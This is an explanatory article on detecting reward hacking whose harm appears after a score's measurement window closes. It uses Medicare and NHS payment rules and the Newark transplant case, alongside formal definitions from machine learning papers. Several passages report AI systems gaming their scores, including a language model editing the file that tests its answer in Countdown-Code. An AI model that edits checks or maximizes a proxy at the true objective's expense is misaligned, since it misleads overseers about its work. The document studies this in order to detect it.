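# Detecting reward hacking whose harm appears after the measurement window closes

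## Reward hacking, measurement windows and how hospitals are paid

Reward hacking means raising a measured score in a way that damages the outcome the score was meant to track. The term comes from machine learning, where a system trained to collect as much numerical reward as it can sometimes does so without doing the job. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention a boat in a racing game that spun in circles picking up bonus items instead of following the track, and, outside computing, universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective. In both examples an observer can see the damage as it happens. Detection is harder when the score covers a fixed period and the damage appears afterward, because by then the score is final and often nobody is looking.

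American transplant programs worked for years under a score of this kind. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs federal health insurance for older Americans, set quality standards in 2007 that depended on the share of patients still alive one year after surgery. A program that fell too far below its expected rate risked an audit and the loss of its Medicare funding. ProPublica's *Audio Shows Hospital Kept Vegetative Patient on Life Support* describes recordings of 2019 staff meetings at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey. In one, a surgeon recalled a lung transplant patient who stayed in the hospital until day 366, left for rehabilitation and died that same day, and who therefore counted as a one-year survivor.

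The recordings also concern a 61-year-old man who received a heart in September 2018 and never woke up. Six of the 38 people who had heart transplants there in 2018 had already died within a year of surgery, which put survival at 84.2 percent. A seventh death would have cut it to 81.6 percent, against a national figure of 91.5 percent. The program's director told his staff not to offer the family palliative care until a year after the surgery. He called this unethical but defended it on the ground that a program saves nobody once regulators shut it down. The hospital replied that selected excerpts, out of context, may distort the intent of the conversations. Whatever the intent, the one-year survival rate would not have counted a death on day 366 or reflected months of treatment whose alternatives nobody had explained to the family.

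An *optimizer* here is any process that selects actions because they raise a measured score. It need not have a mind or find the best action available. Skalse and colleagues treat optimization as a search that produces a series of candidates and tends to move toward those with higher reward. Training a neural network fits that description, and so does a hospital whose managers keep the discharge practices that make money and drop those that lose it. The *proxy* is the quantity measured and rewarded in place of the true objective, which is the outcome people care about. In Newark the proxy was survival to one year, and the true objective was presumably something like a long and tolerable life with the new organ. The *measurement window* is the period whose events count toward the score.

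*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the usual definition of *reward hacking*, in which an agent finds a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the proxy while decreasing the true reward. This definition doesn't specify what the decrease is relative to. Skalse and colleagues compare policies in pairs. They call a proxy hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ would raise the expected proxy reward but lower the expected true reward, or J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′), where J is a policy's expected total reward. They prove that almost any proxy is hackable in this sense if the optimizer may choose among all policies. Laidlaw and colleagues instead use a fixed reference policy. Under their definition, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the policy that is best on the proxy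 must do worse on the true reward than the reference policy. For hospitals, the natural reference is what they would have done without the payment rule. Nobody observes that directly, and much of the difficulty in this subject comes from having to estimate it.

Laboratory work on reward hacking mostly avoids the problem of delay. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a language model has to write an arithmetic expression that equals a target number, and it can cheat by editing the file that tests its answer. The experimenters can check immediately whether the expression solves the original problem. The paper says such research requires that the proxy and the true reward can differ, and that the true reward can be computed exactly and with little computation. Delayed harm fails the second requirement because the true outcome does not exist yet at the time of scoring.

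### Follow-up time and calendar time

Harm can appear late in follow-up time or late in calendar time. Follow-up time runs from a patient's admission or discharge, or from the start of one AI episode. Calendar time runs from the day a payment rule or training change took effect. Suppose a rule changes in October 2012. If a patient is discharged that November and dies 60 days later, the death is late in follow-up time but early in calendar time. A death 10 days after a discharge in 2017 is early in follow-up time, but it occurs more than four years after the rule change.

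Scores usually have cutoffs on both scales, and people who work under them know it. The Newark director wanted his heart patient alive on June 30, the date of the next semiannual report on transplant survival, because a death too late for that report would delay the problem by six months. He also wanted the patient alive in September, one year after the operation. The June date applied to every patient in the program, but the September date depended on when this patient had his operation.

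The causes of lateness differ too. Harm can come late in follow-up time because patients deteriorate slowly, as when one goes home weak, eats badly and dies of an infection in the seventh week. Harm comes late in calendar time when the optimizer takes a while to find the exploit, or when a reserve that had been protecting patients runs down. Skalse and colleagues point to training runs in which the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. An evaluator who stopped before the collapse would have missed the problem.

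To detect deaths on day 60 or day 200, a researcher must link each hospital stay to a date of death months later, but patients from a single year may be enough. Detecting a harm that builds up over years requires taking the same measurement, with the same definitions, on successive groups of patients, though a short follow-up may be enough. *Effects of Medicare's Prospective Payment System on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Draper, Rogers and colleagues, 2006) summarizes a RAND study that partly did both. It followed patients for 180 days after admission and compared people hospitalized in 1981 and 1982, before a change in payment, with people hospitalized in 1985 and 1986, after it. The study could not have detected a harm that first appeared on day 250 or one that first appeared in 1990.

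### Payment by cost, payment by case, and the readmission penalty

Until 1983 Medicare reimbursed hospitals for what they had spent. According to The Incidental Economist's *Nearly forgotten Medicare hospital payment history*, the program paid a guaranteed profit on some or all of those costs into the early 1980s, so a hospital could raise its absolute profit by raising its costs. Mayes's history of the reform that followed, *The Origins, Development, and Passage* (2006), includes the judgment that cost reimbursement "encouraged people to do more". The rule rewarded long stays and extra services without measuring whether they helped the patient.

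Congress replaced it in 1983 with prospective payment, a fixed price per stay that depends on the patient's diagnosis group. Medicare still uses this principle, though the rules have become more complex. MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2025), a guide from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, lists 772 groups for fiscal 2026, each with a weight based on how much such patients usually cost to treat. The hospital receives a base rate ($6,753 for operating costs, before adjustment for local wages and other factors) multiplied by that weight. It generally receives the same payment whether the patient stays four days or seven, so it bears the cost of the three extra days.

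As an exception, Medicare covers 80 percent of the costs above a high threshold when a stay is extraordinarily expensive. It also pays less than the full price when a hospital discharges a patient at least a day sooner than is typical for the group and the patient goes to another hospital or, in certain groups, to a nursing facility, home health care or a similar service. MedPAC says this transfer rule is meant to counter the incentive to shift care and its cost elsewhere. But the rule does not reduce payment when a patient goes home early with no follow-on care.

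So prospective payment rewards short, cheap stays, and the price doesn't depend on what happens after the patient leaves. *Hip Fracture Outcomes in People Age 50 and Over*, from OTA, a research office that then served Congress, illustrates what the price can leave out. Among hip fracture patients whom hospitals sent home, the share with at least one medical instability, most often new incontinence or new confusion, rose from 9 percent before prospective payment to 17 percent after it. Among those who went to nursing homes, the share rose from 26 to 27 percent.

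A hospital can also have conflicting incentives for a single patient. The survival rate gave the Newark hospital a reason to keep the heart transplant patient. But according to ProPublica, administrators kept asking why he was still there, since hospitals prefer short stays and this one was paying for his.

If hospitals are paid only a fixed price per stay, they usually receive a second payment when a patient leaves too early and comes back. CMS began publishing hospitals' readmission rates for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia in 2009, according to MedPAC's *Mandated report* (2018). Congress then added a financial penalty, the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program (HRRP), in the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act (2010). The act became law in March 2010 and the program cut payments for discharges from October 1, 2012, so hospitals had two and a half years' notice. A study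 of whether deaths changed when the policy began therefore has to choose 2009, 2010 or 2012 as the start, and the choice can affect the answer.

CMS penalizes hospitals for excess readmissions, meaning more than it would expect given a hospital's patients. CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* defines a readmission as an unplanned return to the same or another applicable acute care hospital within 30 days of discharge, whatever the diagnosis on return. The first stay, called the index stay, must be for one of six conditions or procedures: the original three plus chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, coronary bypass surgery, and hip or knee replacement. CMS will add sepsis in fiscal 2030, according to its *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). CMS can cut a hospital's base payments by up to 3 percent for all its Medicare stays, including those for other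 conditions. The penalty is also based on a calendar window, which for fiscal 2026 covers discharges from July 2021 through June 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS*.

Hospitals do better under HRRP when fewer discharged patients are readmitted within 30 days. They can achieve this through better discharge planning, but also by turning away a sick patient who comes back on day 20 or delaying the admission until day 31. A patient who dies at home on day 12 without returning adds nothing to the readmission count. A separate CMS program scores deaths after some of the conditions HRRP covers and redistributes 2 percent of base payments among hospitals, but that 2 percent also depends on measures of safety, efficiency and patient experience. Its mortality window is also 30 days, so a death on day 45 doesn't reduce the hospital's payment under either program.

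### What the hospital record can and cannot stand for

Few other optimizers have left as good a record as hospitals. Binkowski, Fout and colleagues (2026) count 3,095 hospitals and 6.5 million stays in traditional Medicare in 2024, most of them under one set of payment rules, but exposure to those rules varies. Medicare still pays about 1,350 small rural hospitals based on their costs, cancer and children's hospitals have their own arrangements, and CMS exempts Maryland from the readmission penalty. Among hospitals that face the penalty, some lose close to the maximum and most lose under 1 percent. Researchers can compare these groups, but the comparison isn't an experiment, because a rural hospital with a couple of dozen beds differs from a city teaching hospital in much more than its payment rule. Medicare also records when its members die, because death ends their coverage, so the date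 is available whether or not any program scores it. Researchers can therefore check the true outcome, as they can in a laboratory, but they have to wait months or years for it instead of computing it instantly.

Hospitals differ from a trained model in at least two ways that weaken the comparison. First, doctors and nurses have duties that no payment rule gave them. The American Medical Association's code of ethics, which ProPublica contrasts with the conduct in Newark, tells physicians to discuss the goals of care candidly with whoever speaks for a patient who cannot. Many clinicians will keep a frail patient an extra night at a loss. Training adjusts a model toward whatever scored well, so any restraint has to come from the score or from what the model learned earlier. Second, hospital managers can read the regulations and know the day on which the window closes, which a model in training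 may never learn. The first difference might make the effect smaller in hospitals than in models, but the second could make it larger, so the hospital effect is not a safe lower bound or a good guide to the size of the effect in AI. The methods for finding it are more likely to carry over.

The other weakness is the lack of evidence about intent. Recordings like those from Newark are rare, and researchers ordinarily have only billing claims, with dates and diagnosis codes. A claim for a four-day stay looks the same whether a manager wanted to protect the hospital's margin or a physician thought that bed rest harms old people. Reward hacking as defined above does not require intent, so researchers can in principle identify it from claims alone, though they lack the most direct evidence of why people acted as they did.

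### Finding late harm and finding its cause

Calling a harm optimizer-induced means claiming that the incentive caused it, so that without the incentive there would have been less harm or none. Detecting such harm therefore requires both looking past the end of the window to find it and showing that the incentive produced it. Following patients to day 90 can reveal many deaths that sicker patients or a bad flu winter would explain. A careful comparison of penalized and exempt hospitals can miss the harm altogether if it counts deaths only to day 30.

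In the RAND study, Draper and colleagues report that after prospective payment began, the share of patients who left the hospital in unstable condition rose by 3 percentage points. Within 90 days of discharge, 16 percent of unstable patients died, compared with 10 percent of stable ones. Yet mortality fell for all five conditions in the study. The researchers conclude that the change in payment did not harm outcomes overall. They may be right, but care had already been improving before 1983, and deaths might have fallen further under the old rule. The researchers had no comparison group of hospitals outside the new system because, they write, the whole country switched at once.

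If instability caused the entire six-point gap in deaths, 3 more unstable patients in every hundred would mean about 2 extra deaths per thousand discharges, or thousands of deaths across several million stays a year. That assumption makes the estimate high, since unstable patients were probably sicker to begin with. An increase of this size would be very hard to see in a before-and-after comparison of 16,758 patients, during a period when hospital care was getting better anyway.

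## How harm ends up outside the measurement window

Some patients in the RAND study went home unstable, so they were still at risk after the hospital stay that Medicare was paying for had ended. In cases like this, the score misses harm because the harm has moved to a setting where nobody measures it. An optimizer can also postpone an event past the cutoff, deplete a reserve that had been preventing the event, or change who or what is counted. The harm ends up in a different place in each case, which determines whom a researcher has to follow and for how long.

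### Four routes

Hospitals can shorten the waits they report by lengthening ones they don't. From 2001 the English government rated National Health Service hospitals from zero to three stars, and chief executives risked their jobs if their hospitals missed a few key targets. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes an eye service in Bristol that met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. The reported wait fell, but the delays harmed existing patients, at least 25 of whom lost their vision over two years. The case comes from *On target?*, a report by Parliament's Public Administration Select Committee. The figure of 25 is based on clinical incident forms and is probably too low, though the committee's chairman complained in a parliamentary debate that the press had inflated it from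 tens to thousands (UK Parliament, 2004).

A new target for follow-up appointments would not have restored those patients' sight. Turner (2022) raises the same problem for AI agents in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. If a faulty reward leads a factory robot to break expensive equipment, the designers can correct the reward immediately, but the equipment will still be broken.

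Deaths can also move to another setting, since a score that counts only deaths in the hospital improves whenever a dying patient is discharged. *Comparing hospital mortality*, a study of heart attack, stroke and hip fracture patients, therefore recommends counting deaths within 30 days wherever they occur. This removes the benefit of discharging dying patients, but deaths after 30 days still aren't counted. *Mortality in Dutch hospitals* also argues for longer follow-up, but warns that later deaths may reflect transfers and other health policies more than what the hospital did.

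Postponement moves an event to a later date in the same setting. Bevan and Hood's longer article, *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), cites surveys by the British Medical Association on how hospitals met a target of seeing emergency patients within four hours. Many hospitals brought in extra staff for the measurement period and cancelled operations scheduled for it, so emergency waits looked good during that time. This harmed surgical patients, who waited longer, and emergency patients who arrived after the extra staff had gone. The surveys establish that hospitals did this, but Bevan and Hood don't estimate how many patients it hurt. The cutoff was a calendar date, like the June reporting date at Newark.

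Harm takes longer to appear when an action wears down a reserve. A hospital that cuts nursing posts saves money at once, and the remaining nurses may cover the gap for months. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) simulates the same process with cash and customer goodwill. A language model does the buying for a produce wholesaler over 90 days. If for three weeks it delivers 10 percent less than restaurants ordered, they eventually cut their orders by two-thirds. It can prevent this with emergency purchases, but these cost about two and a half times the wholesale price and use up money needed for later stock. When the researchers optimized a score for restocking single items, the daily score rose and the 90-day profit fell. They attribute the fall to costs that link one morning to the next, such as delivery fees, aging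 stock and shared cash.

An optimizer can also improve a score by changing which people or events are counted. Bevan and Hood mention anecdotal evidence that surgeons became reluctant to operate on high-risk patients once their death rates were public. About 2 percent of patients die in such operations, so for a surgeon who does 100 a year, one extra death raises the rate from 2 to 3 percent. Turning away the riskiest patients lowers the published rate but harms people who might have gained most from surgery. Following the surgeon's patients for ten years would not reveal this harm, because the people turned away are not among them. A researcher would have to follow everyone with the diagnosis. Hospitals can also change what is counted by relabeling it. Some English hospitals met a target for getting emergency patients into beds by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds, and an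 American hospital can keep a returning patient under observation without recording an admission.

### The scored and the unscored return

All four routes fit one definition. Let r_t be the reward on day t of follow-up, for instance one unit for each day that a patient is alive, and let H be the day on which the window closes. For a policy π, write S(π) for the expected total reward before day H, the *scored return*, and U(π) for the expected total from day H onward, the *unscored return*. The true objective is their sum. Replacing π with another policy π′ hacks the window if

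S(π′) > S(π) and S(π′) + U(π′) < S(π) + U(π).

In words, the score improves, but the loss outside what it measures is larger than the gain inside. "Outside" usually means later, but U can also include people and places that the score omits. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) use the term *scope* for a proxy that measures the right thing over a restricted domain, whether in time or space. Their example is a city that monitors speeds only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. When they trained simulated cars on a proxy that covered only the speed of traffic near a merge, the true reward fell abruptly as they made the model larger.

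The second inequality excludes much of what people call gaming. Davies warns in *Targets alone will not solve the NHS backlog* that badly designed targets can do more harm than good, but also cites good evidence that the four-hour emergency target substantially reduced mortality. If that is right, a hospital could have cancelled operations to meet the target and still have done more good than harm. Evidence of a trick is therefore not enough to establish reward hacking, and someone also has to weigh the gains against the losses.

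A short window tends to look like a good proxy before anyone optimizes it. Everyone alive on day 180 was also alive on day 30, so survival to the two dates is correlated. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* restates it, Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. Their paper, *Correlated Proxies* (2024), explains that a measure without this correlation was never a good proxy, so its failure is arguably not reward hacking. But the correlation describes the behavior of the reference policy and may not hold for the new policy that optimization produces. In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues studied, the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation, and hacking occurred anyway.

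### Why leaving out the later terms is unsafe

A 30-day score offers little protection against reward hacking, even if it only leaves terms out of the true objective and adds nothing false. Skalse and colleagues show why. They prove that two reward functions are unhackable across all stochastic policies (those that may choose each action with any probability) only if one of them is constant, so that every policy earns the same under it, or if the two rank all policies identically.

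The reasoning depends on *visit counts*, the expected number of times that a policy leads to each situation and takes each action there. A policy's return is a weighted sum of its visit counts, with the rewards as weights. Each reward function therefore has one direction in which small changes to the visit counts raise the return fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. Stochastic policies make such small changes possible, since a hospital that sends 30 percent of its pneumonia patients home on day four could send 31 percent. (To apply the theorem to a window, the description of each situation has to include the day, so that the proxy can pay nothing from day H onward.)

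If the optimizer can affect both S and S + U, the theorem implies that they rank all policies alike only when U equals a constant plus a fixed multiple of S, and that multiple is greater than −1. Truncation is therefore harmless if nothing the optimizer does affects events after day H, because U is then constant. It is also harmless if each unit gained early always leads to a fixed further gain later, or to a fixed loss of less than one unit. Prompt antibiotics for pneumonia may come close to producing such a fixed further gain, since a patient saved in the first week usually goes on living. But the relation has to hold for every available policy, including those nobody has tried yet.

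Skalse and colleagues stress that a proxy can be hackable without causing harm. Their definition treats trivial and catastrophic reversals alike and includes policies that no optimizer is likely to find. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies conditions under which harm does follow. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, a robot's objective includes only some of them, and all of them draw on limited resources. If the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If a tolerable outcome also requires that no attribute fall too far, there is no limit to how badly off the person can end up, provided that the omitted attributes can fall low enough. If health after day 30 is an omitted attribute, the argument is strong where early and late care compete for the same nurses and money, but weak where good early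 care also prevents later illness.

### When a short window is good enough

Truncation does little damage if the later rewards hardly matter. A *discount factor* γ expresses how much they matter by multiplying the reward on day t by γ^t. With γ = 0.99 per day and one unit of reward available every day, the weights 1, 0.99, 0.99² and so on add up to 100. A 30-day window leaves out about 74 percent of that total, because 0.99^30 is roughly 0.74.

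A discount of 0.99 per day is severe, since it makes a day of life a year from now worth about 2.5 percent of a day of life today. At 3 percent per year, more than 99 percent of the weight lies beyond day 30. These shares assume that rewards continue forever, but patients die, so the real shares are smaller. At γ = 0.9 per day, only about 4 percent of the weight lies beyond day 30, and a 30-day window would be nearly adequate. An engineer may choose 0.9 to make training easier, but this doesn't change how much the people affected care about next month.

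If each day's reward lies between 0 and 1, a change that raises the scored return can lower the total return by at most the weight outside the window, which is 74 of 100 units here. Reducing that limit to 1 unit would require a window of about 460 days.

A short list of permitted policies can also make a simplified score safe. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The truncated score isn't necessarily one of these safe proxies, however. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one unit. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is safe, but rewarding it for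 the attic alone is unsafe because it would then prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms. In this example, the total value of what the designer leaves out must not exceed the value of each item that stays in. A 30-day window fails this test by a wide margin at γ = 0.99, with 74 units outside the window and at most one unit on any day inside it, though a patient's days are not separate choices as rooms are. With two or three discharge plans to choose from, a hospital could check directly by following patients under each plan for a year and seeing whether the 30-day ranking holds.

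Measurement can also end early if the score includes the value of whatever remains on the last day. Bansal and colleagues' wholesale simulation does this. If earlier shortages have shrunk customers' orders, the final score deducts 28 days of the lost demand at 30 percent of its price. It also writes off stock that the business cannot sell before it spoils. A buyer therefore gains nothing by running down stock and customer demand in the last week. A hospital's payment could similarly depend on the patient's condition on day 30, weighted by what that condition implies for later survival.

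Such a correction requires a forecast, and an optimizer can exploit the forecast's errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a counterpart of the theorem for predictive models. On the same large sets of policies, a model whose ranking differs at all from the true ranking will place some policy above a better one, unless all policies earn the same under the model or in reality. The paper also gives a rough upper limit on the size of such a reversal in terms of δ, the largest error in the model's predicted next-step probabilities. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 extends the horizon tenfold and raises the limit from about 100δ to about 10,000δ, though actual reversals may be much smaller.

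### A worked example with two periods

Suppose a hospital's patients have a daily hazard of death (the death rate among those still alive) of 0.0030 up to day 30 after discharge and 0.0010 from then until day 180. At a constant hazard h, a share exp(−h × d) survives d days. The hospital then moves its follow-up nurses from the later months into the first month, which the score covers. The hazard falls to 0.0028 in the first month and rises to 0.0013 afterward.

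The change lowers deaths by day 30 from about 86 to 81 per 1,000 patients, but raises deaths by day 180 from about 213 to 243. The hospital's score improves by 5 or 6 deaths per 1,000, while the 180-day count worsens by 30. Per 1,000 patients, the group gains about 85 days of life inside the window but loses about 1,900 over the whole 180 days, so the change meets the definition of hacking the window.

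About 36 more patients per 1,000 now die between day 30 and day 180 than before. Very little of this increase comes from postponed deaths, in which a patient saved in the first month is still frail in the second. If the later hazard had stayed at 0.0010, the extra survivors entering that period would have added fewer than one death.

The reverse pattern occurs when a change hastens deaths that would have happened soon anyway. Suppose the hazard rises to 0.0034 in the first month and then falls to 0.00092, because the frailest patients have already died. By day 30 there are 11 extra deaths per 1,000, and by day 180 there are none.

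| Deaths per 1,000 patients by | Day 30 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original care | 86 | 104 | 139 | 213 |
| Nurses moved into the first month | 81 | 104 | 150 | 243 |
| Early deaths hastened | 97 | 113 | 145 | 213 |

An evaluator who checked the death count only on day 180 would conclude that hastening the early deaths had done no harm, although about 950 days of life were lost per 1,000 patients. An evaluator who checked only on day 30 would see the hastened deaths but would approve of moving the nurses. On day 50, moving the nurses would seem to make no difference, because the survival curves with and without the move cross there. No single date gives the right answer for both changes, so the comparison needs the whole survival curve, which shows the share of patients alive on each day of follow-up. Even day 180 is a cutoff, and the gap in deaths from moving the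 nurses is still widening then.

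## Shorter hospital stays and deaths after discharge

A hospital paid a fixed price per stay saves a day's costs by sending a patient home a day sooner. If another patient is waiting for the bed, the hospital also earns its next payment a day earlier.

Under a fixed price, freeing a bed for another patient may be as strong a reason for early discharge as saving money on the current one. Gross and Sacarny (2021) studied a 2008 revision of Medicare's prices that raised payments at some hospitals relative to others. Hospitals that gained more treated more Medicare patients, roughly in proportion to the gain. They hired nurses but also shortened stays, with ambiguous effects on quality. Other pressures can outweigh the incentive to discharge early and lengthen stays even under a fixed price. In traditional Medicare, the average stay rose from 5.8 days in 2017 to 6.3 in 2023, according to the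 American Hospital Association's *Study* (2025).

### Deaths before and after 1983

The 1983 switch to prospective payment is the obvious place to look for harm from this incentive. The RAND study, carried out jointly with the University of California, Los Angeles, drew patients from 300 hospitals in California, Florida, Indiana, Pennsylvania and Texas, as Draper and colleagues describe. Each patient had one of five conditions with high death rates: heart failure, heart attack, pneumonia, hip fracture or stroke. The study adjusted outcomes for how sick patients were on admission. Without that adjustment, a shift of easier cases to outpatient clinics would have left sicker people in the hospital and made care look worse than it was.

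Kahn (1990) reports outcomes for 14,012 of these patients. Between 1981–82 and 1985–86 their stays shortened by 24 percent, and deaths changed as follows.

| Share of patients who died | 1981–82 | 1985–86 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the hospital | 16.1% | 12.6% | −3.5 |
| Within 30 days of admission (adjusted) | 16.5% | 15.4% | −1.1 |
| Within 180 days of admission (adjusted) | 29.6% | 29.0% | −0.6 |
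| Between day 30 and day 180 (by subtraction) | 13.1% | 13.6% | +0.5 |

In-hospital mortality falls whenever stays shorten, even if every patient dies on the same date as before. A hospital manager who saw only the first row would therefore conclude that care had improved enormously, whether or not it had. Suppose that patients die at a steady 1 percent a day, whatever the hospital does. During a 10-day stay, 9.5 percent of them die in the hospital. If the stay shortens by 24 percent, to 7.6 days, the share is 7.3 percent. In-hospital deaths fall by 23 percent, although nobody lives longer. The fall in the RAND data was similar, at 22 percent.

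That match is partly a coincidence. Real death rates decline during a stay, so discharging patients earlier moves fewer deaths out of the hospital than the example implies. Some of the improvement was also real, because deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 1.1 points. Most of the other 2.4 points presumably reflect deaths that happened elsewhere instead. This split is approximate, because Kahn mentions adjusting for sickness only for the 30-day and 180-day figures.

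*Post-discharge mortality* has the opposite fault. It counts deaths within a set time of discharge among patients who left the hospital alive. If a hospital discharges dying patients sooner, more of them die after leaving, so the rate rises even if the discharge did them no harm. *Post-admission mortality* avoids both faults because it counts deaths within a set time of admission, wherever they occur.

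The last row of the table fits the pattern of window hacking, with fewer early deaths and more later ones. Part of the later increase is expected because more patients survived the first month. If the extra survivors had died at the same rate as everyone else alive on day 30, they would account for about a third of the half-point increase. Chance could explain the rest, because samples of about 7,000 patients in each period can easily differ by half a point. The row is consistent with a small delayed harm but is weak evidence for one.

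### The patients who left unstable

Patients' condition at discharge was the clearer warning. Part of their recovery, and part of the risk, had moved out of the hospital. The 3-point increase in unstable discharges was a 22 percent rise, which implies that the share grew from about 14 to about 17 percent. The number of patients who went home unstable rose by 43 percent, so families took on much of the extra care. Kahn also found that, among patients admitted from home, 4 percent more were not discharged home, and an additional 1 percent had prolonged nursing home stays.

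Within 90 days, 16 percent of unstable patients had died, compared with 10 percent of stable patients. This gap does not measure the harm of leaving early, because sicker patients are more likely to be unstable. The payment change probably also changed which patients left unstable. Before 1983, hospitals lost no money by keeping people until they recovered, so the patients who left unstable then may have been those whom more days would not have helped. The patients whom the reform added to this group might have stabilized with two more days of care. They could have been the ones harmed by early discharge even if their risk of death was lower than the earlier group's.

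Nor does the fall in overall mortality rule out such harm. Quality of care rose for heart attack, stroke and heart failure patients, in line with the earlier national trend, and the change in deaths between the two periods is the sum of two parts:

observed change = change that would have happened anyway + effect of the payment rule.

Between the two periods, 180-day mortality fell by 0.6 points, but this is the combined effect of better medicine and the payment rule. If better medicine alone would have lowered mortality by 1.5 points, the rule raised it by 0.9, whereas if better medicine would have lowered it by only 0.2, the rule lowered it by a further 0.4.

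Kahn recommended continued clinical monitoring because the later patients were hospitalized in 1985 and 1986, when hospitals were still learning how to operate under fixed prices.

### Earlier deaths and relocated stays

Prospective payment removed the payment for an additional day or test and changed the average amount that each hospital received. Nearly every hospital lost that extra payment at the same time, which leaves few hospitals for comparison. The average amount, however, fell at some hospitals and not at others.

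Cutler (1995), in *The Incidence of Adverse Medical Outcomes under Prospective Payment*, used these differences. At hospitals whose average price fell, a greater share of deaths occurred in the hospital or shortly after discharge. By one year after discharge, the excess had disappeared. Some patients had apparently lost weeks or months of life, as in the earlier worked example of hastened deaths.

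The excess may instead have persisted but become harder to detect, since many other deaths accumulate over a year. Even if Cutler's finding is right, it concerns hospitals that received less money. A hospital with a smaller budget may cut nurses or delay equipment purchases without discharging anyone sooner, so the early deaths don't by themselves show that shorter stays killed people. Payment cuts in 1997 offer another test of the effect of money.

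Cutler also found that readmissions rose after hospitals stopped being paid for each additional unit of care. He attributes the increase to changes in hospitals' accounting, because patients did not seem to have become sicker. A hospital might, for instance, split one long stay into two shorter ones and collect two payments. In the RAND data, readmission rates did not change for any of the five conditions. Whichever result is closer to the truth, a payment rule can change what hospitals choose to record as an admission, but they have no comparable discretion over the date of a death.

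Average stay length raises a similar difficulty. Newhouse and Byrne (1988), in *Did Medicare’s Prospective Payment System Cause Length of Stay to Fall?*, noted that the familiar figures covered only short-stay, acute care hospitals. When they counted all Medicare patients, the average stay rose between 1981 and 1984, though by 1985 it was below its 1981 level. The immediate cause of the rise was a marked increase in the share of patients who stayed more than 60 days. The data are consistent with such patients moving from ordinary hospitals to hospitals and units exempt from the fixed price.

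If that is what happened, some patients who appeared to have short stays were still in hospital, but at a different facility. This weakens any argument that shorter stays led to later deaths, because those patients had not lost hospital care. It is also a reason to track patients rather than facilities. An ordinary hospital's records would show a discharge on day 12, while Medicare's records for the same person might show another two months of inpatient care.

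### What an extra day does

To learn whether early discharge kills people, a researcher needs patients who are equally healthy but stay for different lengths of time. Comparing all long and short stays gives the wrong answer, because sicker people stay longer and die more often. Bartel, Chan and Kim (2019) made that comparison among heart attack patients in *Should Hospitals Keep Their Patients Longer?* and found that longer stays went with more deaths after discharge. They then looked for an *instrument*, something that changes the length of stay but doesn't otherwise affect whether the patient lives.

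The researchers compared patients by the day of the week they arrived, using Medicare records of 1.3 million weekday admissions between 2000 and 2011. The average heart attack stay lasted 5.3 days, so patients who arrived on a Monday or Tuesday were often due to leave on the weekend. Social workers and home health aides are hard to find then, so hospitals prefer to discharge people earlier, and many of these patients left on Friday. People don't choose the day of a heart attack, and the Monday and Tuesday patients were nearly identical to the other weekday patients in age, other illnesses and procedures.

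With this instrument, the estimated effect changed sign. One more day in the hospital reduced deaths in the 30 days after discharge from 6.12 to 5.72 percent, or 4 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. That is a relative reduction of 6.5 percent, compared with up to 12.8 percent in an earlier draft by Bartel and colleagues that also covered pneumonia. Arriving on a Monday or Tuesday shortened the stay by only about 5 percent, or a quarter of a day on average. The estimate for a full day therefore depends on the minority of patients whose discharge date changed because of the weekend.

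Because Bartel and colleagues count only deaths after discharge, a longer stay can also lower the measured death rate without saving anyone. A patient who will die on day 6 regardless is counted as a death if she goes home on day 5, but as a survivor if she stays and dies in the hospital. To adjust for this, they started the 30-day count one day later for patients who had probably left early. According to their simulations, the two adjustments together make the estimate conservative.

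But billing records don't show exactly who left early. In their main analysis, Bartel and colleagues moved the count for the 5 percent of patients whose stays looked about one day too short, and they tried larger groups in further checks. A 6 percent death rate over 30 days averages 0.2 percent a day, with a higher rate in the first days, so an incomplete correction could account for a noticeable part of a 0.4-point effect. Counting deaths from admission would avoid this problem, but they decided against that measure because care in the first 24 hours may influence it more than the length of the stay does.

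Almond and Doyle, in *After Midnight*, found a cleaner source of variation in how insurers pay for childbirth. Insurers generally cover a set number of days after a birth, and they count days by midnights. The count starts five minutes after a birth at 11:55 p.m. but almost a full day after one at 12:05 a.m., so the mother and child in the second case are covered for an extra night. They compared nearly 100,000 California births between 1991 and 2002 that fell within about 20 minutes of midnight, leaving out the minutes closest to it, where the recorded time was least reliable.

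Babies born after midnight stayed an average of a quarter of a night longer, so about one in four stayed an extra night. They were no less likely to return to the hospital within 28 days or to die within 28 days or a year. In August 1997 a California law began requiring insurers to cover at least 48 hours. The extra night had no detectable benefit either before the law, when it mostly turned one night into two, or afterward, when it mostly turned two into three.

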